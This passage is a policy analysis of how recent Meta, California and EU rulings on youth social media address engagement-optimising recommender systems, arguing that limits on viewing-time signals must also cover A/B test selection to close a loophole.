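Kopp (2026) argues in *Meta Settlement Reaches the Features, Not the Engine* that the settlement does not address the cause of these features, a business that sells young people's attention to advertisers. A company with unchanged incentives could indeed look for other ways to hold attention within the permitted two hours. But the time limit restricts how much attention Meta can sell, so her description is a little too harsh.

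The American measures on personalisation also leave companies mostly free to keep training recommenders on users' responses. California's law restricts the use of a minor's own information to choose which posts the minor sees. A company could still train a model on everyone's engagement, use it to produce one ranking for all minors, and keep updating it with their responses. This feed would follow each child's interests less closely, but its training would still favour posts that hold children's attention in general.

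The Commission's November finding against TikTok comes closest to describing the feedback loop, but its description fits even a model that never retrains. If a model takes a user's viewing history as input, each sad video the user watches can lead it to recommend more sad videos, even though its parameters stay the same. Slower retraining would not fix that, so the Commission is right to target the signal the model uses.

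Stopping the use of viewing time could mean several things, because a company can use it as an input describing the user, a response the model learns to predict, part of the reward, and the measure that decides which version wins an A/B test. TikTok could end the first three uses and keep the fourth. Each model would then ignore viewing time, but the company would keep launching whichever model increased it most, much as the outer loop in Krueger and colleagues' simulations selected for effects that no single learner was trained to produce.

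TikTok already tests its algorithm, so whether the Commission's proposal for regular testing closes that gap depends on what the tests must measure. A useful order would specify measures, such as how often people who pressed "not interested" see similar videos in the following week. It would also forbid TikTok from launching changes that worsen those results, even if people watch for longer.
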